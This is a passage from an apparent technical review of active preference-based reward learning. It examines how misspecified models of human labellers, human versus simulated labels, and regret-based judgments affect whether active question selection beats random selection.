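Some of these biases matter less for comparisons. An optimist misjudges what will happen next, but a person who compares two finished clips can see what happened, as Ghosal and colleagues point out. Myopia can still distort a comparison, because a viewer may give some parts of a clip too much weight.

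Hong and colleagues measured the error in a model of the person by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio of each action's true probability to the probability the model gives it. The divergence is zero when the model is exact.

One contrived case starts from any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, such as how hard to fire a thruster. It assumes a person who behaves almost exactly as the learner expects, except for a narrow spike of extra probability on each action in the data. The spikes make those actions the person's most likely ones under a reward function far from the one the learner infers. Because the spikes are so narrow, the divergence between the person's behavior and the learner's model of it can be arbitrarily small in every situation. The squared error in the learned reward is still more than half the largest possible value.

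Real people are unlikely to deviate at exactly the actions that researchers happened to record. The milder conditions rule out such cases and lead to this bound:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The bound holds if the data identify a single best reward function and if the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters. The second condition must hold for both the person and the model, and c measures how sharply the function curves. Roughly, this condition means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes a person who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. The narrow spikes violate it. The researchers also found a simple navigation problem that violates it, so natural behaviour doesn't always satisfy it.

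They also bounded the divergence itself for particular biases. If a person misjudges how the world responds to their actions, the divergence is at most proportional to the size of that misjudgment. But the multiplier includes 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the person's discount factor for future rewards. At γ = 0.99, this term is 10,000. The bound therefore guarantees that better models eventually lead to better rewards, but it gives little information about how large the error is for a given model.

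The tests were more encouraging than the bound. In simulated grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, small divergences between the learner's model and the demonstrator's behavior came with small errors in the learned reward. To test this with human data, the researchers had ten people play Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate their pooled play. The players tended not to account properly for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the learned reward fell as the researchers shifted the learner's model in stages from near-optimal play to the imitated human play. This test was easy, though, because the imitation averaged over ten people and the learner had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad.

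Hong and colleagues' bound doesn't cover data that the learner selected, but it suggests how selection could make the problem worse. The divergence is an average over the situations in the data, and an active learner changes those situations. In the earlier constructed example, the learner's formula was correct for query B, but on query A it predicted 92.4% accuracy when the person was right only 62% of the time. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.36 on A and zero on B. The average is 0.18 if the learner picks between the queries at random and 0.36 if it always asks A, even though the person behaves the same way in both cases.

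A learner can also be wrong about which options the person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they didn't notice the cheaper one. A learner that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices. In grid-world simulations, most errors about the options did no harm, and the median loss was zero for every type of error. The worst type occurred when the person lacked the best option and had others that the learner didn't know about. Its mean loss was 2.06 and its maximum was 24.7, while the means for the other types were below 0.3. In these cases, the person's demonstration could be the worst one in the learner's set, which led the learner to infer the opposite of what the person wanted. Comparisons mostly avoid this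 problem by showing the person both options.

### Fitting β instead of assuming it

A simple remedy keeps the Boltzmann formula and measures β. Ghosal and colleagues gave a person a known reward function, collected their feedback and chose the β that made this feedback most probable. They fitted a separate β for each type of feedback, since steering a robot well may be harder than choosing the better of two routes.

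The simulated people worked in a 10-by-10 grid of coloured squares, with a reward for each of four colours. The learner used five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions to fit β, then five more to infer an unknown one. The researchers reported regret, which is 0 if the learned reward leads to the best possible behaviour and 1 if it leads to behaviour no better than random.

When the simulated person was Boltzmann-rational, the fitted β worked about as well as the true one. Assuming β = 1 was much worse if the person was noisier than that. The harder tests used people with systematic biases, which no value of β describes exactly. Fitting β reduced regret when the learner watched demonstrations from myopic people or from people who care mainly about the most intense moment of an experience, but it didn't help with optimists.

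When a simulated person had both myopia and the bias towards intense moments, regret was 0.37 ± 0.12 with β = 1, 0.11 ± 0.08 with the fitted β and 0.05 ± 0.10 with an exact model of the biases. Fitting β, a single number, therefore removed most of the regret. It also helped with comparisons by myopic people, although even an exact model could recover the reward only over a narrow range of myopia. With emergency stops, in which the person halts the robot partway, the improvement was slight and not significant.

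Part of the benefit comes from a lower β. In one test with myopic demonstrations, lowering the assumed β from 1 to 0.5 without fitting brought the results closer to those of the fitted learner, while raising it to 5 made them worse. But β can't correct the direction of a bias. Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting fails when the candidate reward functions all explain the biased behaviour about equally well or badly.

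The value of β also determines which type of feedback is worth asking for. Comparisons were more informative than demonstrations at low β, but less informative at high β. A noisy person who can demonstrate any route will often pick one that reveals little, whereas a comparison can limit the choice to two routes that reveal more. In another case of the β experiment described earlier, the learner overestimated β for every type of feedback, and comparisons were the most reliable type. In that case, the learner needed the correct β values both to choose the feedback and to interpret it.

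### The user study

Seven people, aged 21 to 58, tested the method. Each gave 25 demonstrations and then 25 comparisons, with five of each per reward function. They could see the reward functions on the screen. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations difficult. The game ran at six steps per second, the controls were slippery, and the agent kept sliding when a participant didn't press a key. For comparisons, participants had unlimited time and could see how many steps each route spent on each colour.

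For each reward function, the researchers fitted β to the feedback on the other four and compared the fitted value with a default of β = 1. This gave 35 trials, five per person. The paper shows the regrets in a chart and reports p-values from paired t-tests. If the tests treated the 35 trials as independent, the p-values correspond to the approximate effect sizes below, in standard deviations of the paired differences.

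| Feedback | p-value | Approximate effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| Comparisons only | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Active choice between the two | 0.0001 | 0.74 |

Trials from the same person aren't independent, and their calibration data overlap, so the evidence is weaker than a p-value of 0.0001 suggests. It's still reasonable to conclude that fitting β helped the active learner, most likely by steering it away from the difficult demonstrations.

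The study compared active selection with a fitted β to active selection with a default β, but did not test random selection. A learner that selects at random also needs a β to interpret answers, so fitting might have improved random selection just as much. The gain from active selection over random selection could therefore have grown, shrunk or stayed the same.

The study also provides little evidence about choosing among comparisons, which is what most active reward learning does. Participants gave all their demonstrations before starting the comparisons, so the active learner could only choose from stored feedback, with five demonstrations and five comparisons per reward function. It mainly decided which type of feedback to use. On comparisons alone, where participants were close to optimal, fitting β made no detectable difference.

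Calibration also has a practical drawback, since people must judge by a reward function that someone else wrote. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, avoid this by estimating β and the reward from the same answers. The learner can't separate β from the scale of the rewards using the answers alone, so it has to rely on its priors for both.

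Park and Collins designed their method for assistive robots and tested it on 30 simulated users. They added noise to the robot's movements, the measured outcomes and the users' evaluations, and in some tests the users gradually adapted to the robot. They report that the method worked across noise levels and with changing users. They tested the learned reward on a balanced mix of pairs with small and large reward gaps, so that it couldn't score well by getting only the easy pairs right. However, the improvement they emphasise is over information gain, another active method.

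### Which errors threaten the active gain

Tests with a random arm are few, but together with those described in the previous section they suggest a pattern.

| How the simulated person departs from the learner's formula | Source | Active selection compared with random |
|---|---|---|
| Calls close pairs a tie | Lee and colleagues | Ahead |
| Makes random errors after comparing the options | Keswani and colleagues | Ahead, even with high noise |
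| Changes priorities from one question to the next | Keswani and colleagues | About level at almost every noise level |
| Uses if-then rules on a few features | Keswani and colleagues | Level or behind |
| Distorts probabilities and treats losses differently from gains | Sloman and colleagues | Behind |

The gain from active selection seems to persist when errors obscure a person's preferences without changing them. More answers then bring the learner closer to the true reward, and active selection speeds this up. The gain shrinks or reverses when the learner's model can't represent how the person decides. This pattern is tentative because the studies used different learners and tasks.

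If it holds, B-Pref's Myopic teacher should threaten the gain from active learning more than the other teachers do. The Stoc and Mistake teachers make errors, but over many repetitions they still choose the better clip more often than the worse one. Myopic can choose the worse clip every time because that clip ends well. The learner also cannot represent this preference, since it weights every moment of a clip equally.

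Information gain with a wrong noise formula is the case where theory predicts the most trouble, but it is the least tested. Lee and colleagues left information gain out, and Ghosal and colleagues used it without comparing it with random selection. Zhou and Biyik included random selection, but their main experiments used noiseless labels. B-Pref has no teacher whose errors depend on what a clip shows apart from its rewards, which is the kind of noise defined in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It also doesn't mix teachers of differing reliability.

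Running Zhou and Biyik's main experiment with all six B-Pref teachers would be an easy way to fill part of this gap. It would need six times as many simulated answers but no human participants.

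## How do real people's answers differ from a simulated labeller's?

Whether active selection keeps its advantage seems to depend on the kind of error labellers make. Researchers can find out which kind real people make using a single selection rule. They have people and a program judge clips from the same task, choose the questions for both by that rule, and compare the labels or the agents that learn from them.

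### Early comparisons on robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues compared human labels with labels from a noiseless oracle on eight simulated robotics tasks. For each task they trained one agent with 700 human labels and others with 350, 700 or 1,400 oracle labels, then scored every agent on the task's true reward. Depending on the task, 700 human labels were about as useful as 350 to 700 oracle labels.

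Human labels did clearly better than simulated ones on one task, Ant, in which a four-legged robot learns to move. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and this turned out to help the robot learn to walk. The true reward also included a hand-written bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. The advantage therefore came more from the instructions than from people's judgment.

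These results are only a rough guide. Each human curve comes from a single training run, while each oracle curve averages five, and reinforcement learning results can vary a lot between runs. One of the researchers answered the questions for two tasks, and on a third, a contractor departed from the labelling schedule. The researchers had also removed the penalty for large motor forces from the true reward, because a person watching a video can't see them. This brought the oracle closer to a human viewer than the original reward would have.

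On seven Atari games, agents trained on 5,500 human labels did about as well as agents trained on the same number of oracle labels, or slightly worse, and often about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer oracle labels. Christiano and colleagues suggested three possible reasons: contractors made mistakes, they judged by different standards, and they worked at an uneven pace, which bunched the labels in particular stretches of play. Q\*bert and Enduro were exceptions. On Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a racing game, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, and the agent trained on their labels beat one that had learned from the game's own score.

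Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, went further in separating mistakes from differences of opinion. They used nine games and up to 6,800 labels per game, which took about nine hours at 750 labels an hour. Their agents also learned from an expert's recorded play. Human and simulated labels gave similar results on most games. Human labels were better only on Beamrider and clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

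The contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs. To see how much this mattered, the researchers made the oracle err at various rates. Error rates in the human range did little harm on most games but significant harm on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a maze of rooms and rarely scores. Random mistakes therefore can't explain the poor results on Breakout and Pong.

On those two games, the contractors wanted something different from what the score rewards. They cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, and the agent learned that losing the ball was sometimes worthwhile, because an easy hit follows the restart. On Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, which the game's score does not penalize, and the agent became passive. The contractors judged this way even though they were told to consider only the outcome visible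 in the clip.

Some of the differences were less serious because they made the learned reward less precise without changing what it favoured. The contractors' labels on Q\*bert, for example, didn't capture fine distinctions, such as whether the character had covered one tile or two, but the learned reward still tracked the score well over longer stretches of play.

Christiano and colleagues chose their questions by ensemble disagreement. Ibarz and colleagues tried this method but found that it did no better than choosing clips uniformly at random and slowed down updates to the reward model, so they used random selection instead. Most of their experiments used the oracle, so this finding probably rests on simulated labels. The two papers also used different learning algorithms, and only the second used demonstrations, so comparing their results does not isolate the effect of active selection.

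### Fifty people for every pair

The most thorough comparison is *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* by Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024). They objected that earlier researchers had tried human labels only briefly, usually on their own new method, and had not checked whether their results from simulated labellers also held with human ones.

The researchers used a simulated two-legged robot with three tasks: standing, walking and running. The robot first moved about for 10,000 steps without any information about the task. Ten rounds of questions followed, 20,000 steps apart, with the last at step 190,000. In each round, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of clips. They could choose either clip, call them equally good or answer "cannot tell". The most common answer became the label, unless it was "cannot tell", in which case the researchers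 dropped the pair. They then used 100 of the remaining pairs to update the reward model, so each policy (the rule by which the robot acts) learned from 1,000 labels. Across the study, 2,033 people from 46 countries gave an average of 138 answers each, or about 280,000 in total.

A second set of policies learned from 1,000 labels given by a noiseless oracle, and a third set trained directly on the true reward. The researchers divided the reward that each label-trained policy earned by the reward that the third set earned at the same point in training. A score of 1 means that the label-trained policy earned as much as policies trained on the true reward. The table shows averages over ten runs.

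| Training steps | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 190,000 | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 0 to 190,000 | Oracle | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 190,000 to 500,000 | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 190,000 to 500,000 | Oracle | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Human and simulated labels gave almost the same results up to the last round of questions. After that, the policies trained on simulated labels did better on all three tasks, and much better on standing, where the policies trained on human labels stopped improving.

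The gap opened after labelling ended. For the last 310,000 steps, the reward models had to score behaviour better than almost anything in their training data, and the models trained on human labels did this less well than those trained on the oracle's. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people are less able than the oracle to guide the robot once its behaviour resembles the target.

Human and simulated labellers answered identical questions only in the first round. The robot had not yet received any feedback, so the clips were the same for every task and both kinds of labeller. In later rounds, the clips depended on each policy and the questions depended on each reward model, so differences in both the labels and the questions affect the results.

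In that first round, human labels did better. The researchers removed 27 of the 200 pairs because the crowd couldn't judge them, trained reward models on the rest, and then trained the policies for another 20,000 steps.

| First round only | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with human labels | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Score with oracle labels | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Share of pairs with the same label | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.58 |

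On running, the crowd and the oracle gave the same label to only 58% of the pairs, yet the two policies performed almost equally well. Some of the mismatches were pairs that the crowd called equal. The oracle reports a tie only if two clips have exactly the same total reward, which never happened in this round. The crowd therefore picked the worse clip in fewer than 42% of the pairs.

Metcalf and colleagues think these ties explain the human advantage. The robot was mostly flailing at this stage, but the oracle still picked a winner for each pair, however small the difference in reward, and the learner treated that choice as a clear preference. The explanation fits the B-Pref result on Quadruped, where a simulated teacher that labelled close pairs as equal produced better agents than the perfect oracle did. If it is right, a program with a tie threshold would have the same first-round advantage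 as people.

### What the crowd agreed on

The researchers also measured how far the participants agreed with one another, using Fleiss' kappa. This statistic compares the share of answers on which two randomly chosen raters agree with the share expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. Suppose that 40% of all answers favour the first clip, 40% favour the second and 20% are ties. Two people answering at random in these proportions would agree on 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 36% of pairs. A kappa of 0.1 would then mean that two raters agree on about 42% of pairs, and a kappa of 0.45 would mean about 65%.

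The crowd's kappa roughly spanned those two values, rising from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last across all three tasks. People therefore agreed least when their labels were more useful than the oracle's, and their agreement was highest just before the policies trained on their labels fell behind.

Random mistakes do not easily explain this, because they would have lowered agreement in the later rounds. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that comparisons became easier as training went on, since one clip in a pair was more often clearly the better example of the task. But they also conclude that labelling became harder near the end, because the policies stopped improving. Both can be true if the participants increasingly agreed on something other than the true reward.

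The results for standing fit this reading best. By the eighth round, participants agreed strongly with one another on most of the standing pairs, yet over all of training the crowd matched the oracle least on this task, which also ended with the largest gap in performance. The true reward may set a stricter standard than viewers do. According to the formula in *Residual Reward Models*, three quarters of the walker's reward for standing comes from the height of its torso and the rest from keeping the torso vertical. A walker that keeps its torso vertical at a height of 0.9 metres, when the target is 1.2, earns about 67% of the full reward, though many people would probably say it was standing.

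When human labels and the true reward disagree, the reward is sometimes at fault. The policy that learned to walk from human labels was running, with both feet off the ground at once. But the walking reward has no penalty for going faster than the target speed, so a running robot can still get the full reward for walking.

Taking the majority of 50 answers also gives human labels with far fewer random errors than those in most reward-learning systems, which collect one answer per pair. If a single rater picks the better clip 62% of the time, as in the earlier example of a hard question, and raters' mistakes are independent, the majority of 50 raters would be right about 95% of the time. The difference in errors would be especially large in the early rounds, when agreement was poor.

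Voting doesn't remove errors that people share. If 62% of raters prefer the clip with the lower reward, a majority vote of 50 raters will almost certainly produce the wrong label. The gap that remained in this study therefore probably comes mostly from shared judgments that differ from the true reward, and these errors seem the most dangerous for active selection. The experiment probably underestimates ordinary raters' random errors and shows their systematic errors more clearly.

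Metcalf and colleagues tested the idea of keeping only the pairs on which people agree. Using the first-round labels, they trained one policy on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, one on 100 random pairs and one on the 100 pairs with the lowest agreement.

| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
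| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Choosing the pairs with the highest agreement gave worse results than choosing pairs at random on standing and walking, and similar results on running. Perhaps people agree most on obvious comparisons, and a reward model also needs some close ones. Choosing the pairs with the lowest agreement gave the worst results on every task, so replacing obvious comparisons with ambiguous ones would not help.

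### Two conclusions from one experiment

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that their results justify using synthetic labellers to develop methods and to test which parts of a method matter, but that findings about how well a method performs may not generalise from synthetic labellers to people. They reconcile these conclusions by saying that they expect simulated results to generalise only up to the final round of feedback. However, papers on preference learning usually report how good the agent is at the end of training, which is where synthetic and human labels diverged.

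Every policy in the experiment that learned from labels, human or synthetic, received questions chosen by ensemble disagreement. The experiment shows that human labels led to worse final policies under active selection, but it had no random arm, so it doesn't measure how much better active selection is than random selection for either kind of label. The first conclusion therefore doesn't support using a simulated labeller to choose between the two, even though the selection rule is one part of a method.

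The gap might have been smaller if the questions had been chosen at random. If the participants' idea of what counts as standing differed from the true reward, their answers would have affected the choice of later questions as well as the reward model. Random selection would have avoided only part of this, because the clips would still have come from a policy trained on their labels.

### When people prefer the lower total

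A small study in *Residual Reward Models* shows that people's answers can depart from the true reward even when they can see it. The task was for a simulated robot arm to slide open a window. After a task description and a short practice round, five volunteers compared pairs of animated clips, giving 400 answers in total. The interface displayed each clip's total reward above the animation. The researchers asked the volunteers to avoid ties and to use the number only as a reference when they found a pair ambiguous.

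In the type of comparison the paper uses as an example, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total. They can't have misjudged the totals, which were shown on the screen. The researchers explain that a movement can score well and still look clumsy or indirect. The paper doesn't report how often people made such choices overall.

The display also makes this a lenient test, because volunteers who couldn't decide could consult the true reward, which a person training a real robot doesn't have. This probably brought their answers on close pairs nearer to an oracle's. Both learning methods compared used human labels, so the experiment can't show how an agent with simulated labels would have done on the same task.

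Human labels for Adroit, a set of recordings of a simulated robot hand manipulating objects, disagree with the reward more often. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels contradicted the true reward on 60% of comparisons in one dataset of pen manipulation and 55% in another. The paper calls this noise, but random guessing would contradict the reward only about half the time, so it could produce these figures only by chance in a small sample. At 60%, a learner would get closer to the true reward by reversing every label. The raters must have judged at least some of the pairs by another standard.

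The same paper tested the effect of noise by corrupting labels on four tasks with a four-legged robot. Performance fell for every method as the share of wrong labels approached 50%. Labels near that error rate carry almost no information, whereas the human labels in the pen datasets may well have reflected a different goal.

Human labels can work nearly as well as simulated ones. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested one method on seven datasets, with labels first from a scripted teacher and then from people. The average score was 78.6 with the scripted teacher and 75.5 with people. The whole drop came from two datasets of a walking robot, where scores fell from 66.3 to 59.4 and from 108.1 to 90.8. On the other five, which covered a hopping robot and four tasks for a robot arm, human labels worked about as well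 as scripted ones.

Whether human labels match simulated ones depends heavily on the task, as Christiano and colleagues found in 2017. Walking seems to be a hard case, perhaps because people have firm ideas about what it should look like, while a door is either open or closed. This is only a guess based on a few studies.

### Judging decisions instead of totals

All the simulated labellers so far compare clips by their total reward, although some add noise or discount earlier moments. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue against this approach in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, and propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best available.

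Their definition uses the value of a situation, written V\*, which is the total reward that an ideal agent could expect to earn from that point on. If actions have predictable results, then

regret = V\*(start of clip) − (reward during clip + V\*(end of clip))

The first term is what the agent could have achieved from where the clip began. The bracket is what it did earn, plus what it can still achieve afterwards. A clip in which every action was the best one has a regret of zero, and every mistake adds to it. The choice formula keeps its usual shape, but with regret in place of total reward:

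P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret(B) − regret(A))))

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car starts on course for a crash but escapes with a scrape. Suppose the car loses 5 points for a scrape and 100 for a crash.

| Clip | Value at start | Reward during clip | Value at end | Regret |
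|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds towards the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

A labeller that compares total reward prefers the clip of the car that is about to crash, because its total is 0 and the other clip's is −5. With β = 1, it would choose that clip 99.3% of the time. A labeller that compares regret almost always chooses the clip of the car that escaped, and most people would probably agree.

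The two rules also make different predictions in tasks where the reward is constant until the end. In a maze where the agent loses one point per step, any two clips of the same length that stop short of the exit have the same total, so the usual formula predicts that each is equally likely to be preferred. Suppose that in one two-step clip the agent moves towards the exit, and in the other it moves away. The first has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because the agent wasted two steps and needs two more to get back to where it was. The regret formula gives the first clip a 98% chance of being preferred.

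If chance affects the results of actions, the full definition is based on each decision's expected result rather than its actual one. Buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even in a clip where the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training or interface design can influence which they judge.

To test the theory, the researchers collected human preferences in a grid world, a simple game in which an agent moves between squares. Regret predicted the participants' choices better than total reward did. The researchers then used the same answers to fit one reward function under each rule. Agents trained on the regret-based function tended to perform better on the true reward. This is direct evidence that people follow a different rule from the standard simulated labeller, at least in a game whose actions have predictable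 results.

To judge regret, a person has to recognise what the best action would have been. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that it is less safe to assume people can do this in domains where they have less expertise. Someone who doesn't know how a four-legged robot should recover from a stumble may just compare what they can see.

The two rules give the same answer if both clips start in the same situation and run until the task ends, and if actions have predictable results. Short clips cut from the middle of an agent's behaviour rarely meet these conditions. Christiano and colleagues noted that their clips generally began in different situations and that this made people's answers harder to interpret. The oracle's answers don't have this problem because it only adds up the rewards in each clip.

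The window-opening task may be an example. Its true reward is high whenever the window is open and the robot's hand is near the handle. If a clip starts with the window open, the arm can do nothing useful and still earn a higher total than in a clip where it opens a closed window, which is better behaviour. This may be why some volunteers preferred clips with lower totals, although the paper's explanation is that some high-scoring movements looked clumsy.

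*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) explains that when people judge clips by regret, a learner that makes the usual assumption that they compare total rewards will learn how each action compares with the best one available, and treat this as the reward. A simulated labeller that compares totals can't reveal this error, because it follows the rule that the learner assumes. B-Pref's flawed teachers don't help much either, since they all start from the rewards within each clip and ignore what can happen afterwards.

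Knox and colleagues fitted both formulas to given sets of answers and didn't vary how the questions were chosen, so their results don't measure the gain from active selection. But the usual learner can't represent regret, and this kind of mismatch hurt active selection in simulations.

People's errors also tend to repeat. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who takes the same slightly longer route to work four days in a row. The standard Boltzmann model treats each day's choice as independent, so it still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day. In their experiments with Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, a model built on the assumption that people are consistent predicted human actions far more accurately. They studied actions, not comparisons, but a rater who dislikes a certain style of movement could easily repeat the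 same error from one comparison to the next.

A matched labeller makes a new random error on each question, so a learner can correct for mistakes by asking about similar pairs. If each answer is right 73% of the time, the majority of nine independent answers is right 93% of the time. A consistent rater who gets the first of nine similar pairs wrong will probably get the other eight wrong too. Because active selection often concentrates on a few kinds of pair, it may collect the same mistake more often than random selection does.

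## Does the advantage over random selection survive when people answer?

Robotics researchers have often tested active selection with people, but they have rarely compared it with random selection. Zhou and Biyik made this comparison using stored labels from a crowd and found no gain from active selection. Active selection did clearly better in an earlier experiment, in which ten volunteers taught a robot to play golf. It also did better in several other user studies, but those compared it with something other than random questions.

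### Five learners on simulated labels

Zhou and Biyik used recorded movements from D4RL, a public collection of robot and navigation data. Their twelve tasks included running robots, a robot hand that twirls a pen, and mazes. Each task had 3,000 test pairs and a pool of 150,000 random pairs of 50-step clips, from which both arms drew their questions. Every learner started with eight labelled pairs and then asked 60 questions.

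The reward model was always a small neural network, but the five learners represented their uncertainty about it differently:

- The ensemble trains five networks separately.
- Dropout trains one network and switches off random parts of it to get varied predictions.
- The Laplace approximation also trains one network, then fits a bell curve around the result.
- Last-layer sampling trains most of the network normally and draws many versions of its final layer.
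- PreferenceEKF, the researchers' own method, lets the network change in only 200 directions. After each answer it updates a bell curve over those directions with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool in robotics and signal processing.

After every answer, the researchers calculated the average log probability the reward model gave the test labels. They plotted this log-likelihood against the number of questions and used the normalised area under the curve as the score, so a learner scores well if it improves early.

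The table shows the results when information gain chose the active questions. The last two columns come from the paper. The paper also reports how far active PreferenceEKF was ahead of each other active learner, so all ten arms can be put on one scale by subtraction, with active PreferenceEKF at zero.

| Learner | Random | Active | Active minus random | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | −0.01 | 0 | +0.01 | 0.077 |
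| Last-layer sampling | −0.04 | −0.01 | +0.03 | < 0.001 |
| Ensemble | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Dropout | −0.23 | −0.25 | −0.02 | 0.825 |
| Laplace | −0.25 | −0.21 | +0.04 | 0.011 |

The paper's appendix states that all five active variants outperformed their random counterparts, but the significance tests support this for only three. Zhou and Biyik acknowledge that active PreferenceEKF was on par with its random version.

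The choice of learner mattered more than the choice of questions. PreferenceEKF with random questions scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble with active ones. The two best learners also gained little from active selection, perhaps because they already learned most of what they could from 60 answers with random questions. But a learner that does poorly with random questions won't necessarily gain much from active ones. Laplace and dropout both did worse than the ensemble when questions were random, and they gained much less from active selection.

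Even with simulated labels, the gain was inconsistent. Neither PreferenceEKF nor last-layer sampling beat random selection when questions were chosen by disagreement or entropy. With disagreement, active PreferenceEKF did especially badly on a large maze and on pen movements recorded from a human operator. In a further test on three tasks with image data, active selection helped on some tasks but not others.

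It is also unclear how much these differences affect a robot's behaviour. Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the rewards learned by the active methods, and all of them performed similarly, about as well as policies trained on the true reward or slightly worse. The active learners' scores differed by up to 0.25, so a gain of 0.12 from better questions might not have changed the policies much either. The paper doesn't report this test for random selection.

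### How noisy were the simulated labels?

The paper describes its simulated labels in two incompatible ways. The appendix on human labels describes the annotator as a noiseless oracle. The main text describes noisy labels, and the implementation details describe a Boltzmann-rational labeller (β = 7, applied to normalised totals) that gave the wrong answer on roughly 5–15% of pairs, depending on the task.

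The detailed account is more likely to be right because it gives a coefficient and an error rate, so the gains in the table were probably measured with a noisy labeller rather than a noiseless oracle. A noiseless oracle can inflate the gain from active selection, as the constructed example with queries A and B showed.

A Boltzmann-rational labeller can also favour the learner when the learner's settings are fitted to its error rate. PreferenceEKF has a setting for expected label noise, which Zhou and Biyik set to 0.07 to allow for their simulated labeller's errors. They found that performance was sensitive to this setting. If it is too low, each answer changes the learner's estimates too much, and its predictions improve for a few questions and then steadily get worse. The paper mentions no separate tuning for human labels. If the researchers kept the same setting, they had fitted PreferenceEKF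 to the simulated labeller's error rate but not to people's. Both active and random selection would have suffered, so this doesn't by itself explain why the advantage of active selection disappeared.

### The same learners with labels from a crowd

For the tests with human annotators, Zhou and Biyik used labels that crowd workers had already given for *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2023), a platform and benchmark for learning from human feedback. They ran all five learners on the twelve tasks with both active and random selection. No learner predicted the labels well, and no active version beat its random version. Zhou and Biyik show these results as curves and don't report the size of the differences or any significance tests.

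On simulated labels, active selection had a large advantage over random selection for only one of the five learners, the ensemble. Two others had a small advantage, and PreferenceEKF and dropout had no reliable one. The apparent loss of advantage when people answered could therefore be large only for the ensemble.

The human experiment also had less statistical power, with five runs per task instead of twelve. Based on the paper's effect sizes, if the gains and the variation between runs had been the same as with simulated labels, the ensemble's gain over five runs would have been nearly eight standard errors, last-layer sampling's about three, Laplace's 1.4 and PreferenceEKF's 0.9. Five runs could easily have missed the last two gains even if they were real. The crowd result is therefore fairly good evidence that the ensemble's gain shrank, but weak evidence about most of the other methods.

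#### The pool of questions

The paper doesn't give the size of the human-labelled pool, but it was almost certainly smaller than the simulated one. Contractors in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per answer. At that pace, labelling 150,000 pairs for each of twelve tasks would take 1,500 to 2,500 hours.

A smaller pool hurts active selection if good questions are rare. Suppose a pool has 2,000 labelled pairs per task. If one pair in 10,000 is highly informative, a pool of 150,000 holds about 15 such pairs, while the small pool has an 82% chance of holding none. But if one pair in 20 is highly informative, the small pool holds about 100, more than an active learner can use in 60 questions. A smaller pool could even help with human labels, because it contains fewer questions whose value the noise formula greatly overestimates. Pool size may therefore explain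 part of the null result, but it could explain all of it only if the pool were very small or good questions were very rare.

The answers were also already stored, so no annotator faced a question that an active learner had just chosen. Each pair had a fixed answer, and the learners could select only from pairs that someone else had chosen for labelling. This allows a clean comparison of the two selection rules, but it leaves out how a sequence of actively chosen questions might affect the person answering them.

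#### The score

Simulated test answers come from the known reward, possibly with added noise, whereas with crowd labels the learner has to predict the answers of people who may be inconsistent or disagree with one another. Errors in the test labels can hide a real difference between two reward models, and can reverse it when the models are scored by log-likelihood.

Suppose two models favour the better clip on every test pair, but one gives it a probability of 90% and the other 80%. If all the test labels are correct, the more confident model leads by 0.12 in average log-likelihood. If 10% of the labels are wrong, its lead falls to 0.04, and if 30% are wrong, it trails by 0.13. The scores change even though both models rank every pair correctly, because log-likelihood heavily penalises confident predictions that don't match the label.

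Active selection tends to make a learner confident sooner, so noisy test labels could put it at a disadvantage. Training on noisy labels should make the learner more cautious and limit this effect, though perhaps not within 60 questions. D4RL records the true reward for its movements, so researchers could check this by also scoring the same models against that reward. This would show whether active selection had failed to recover the intended task or only failed to predict the crowd's answers.

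#### The researchers' explanation

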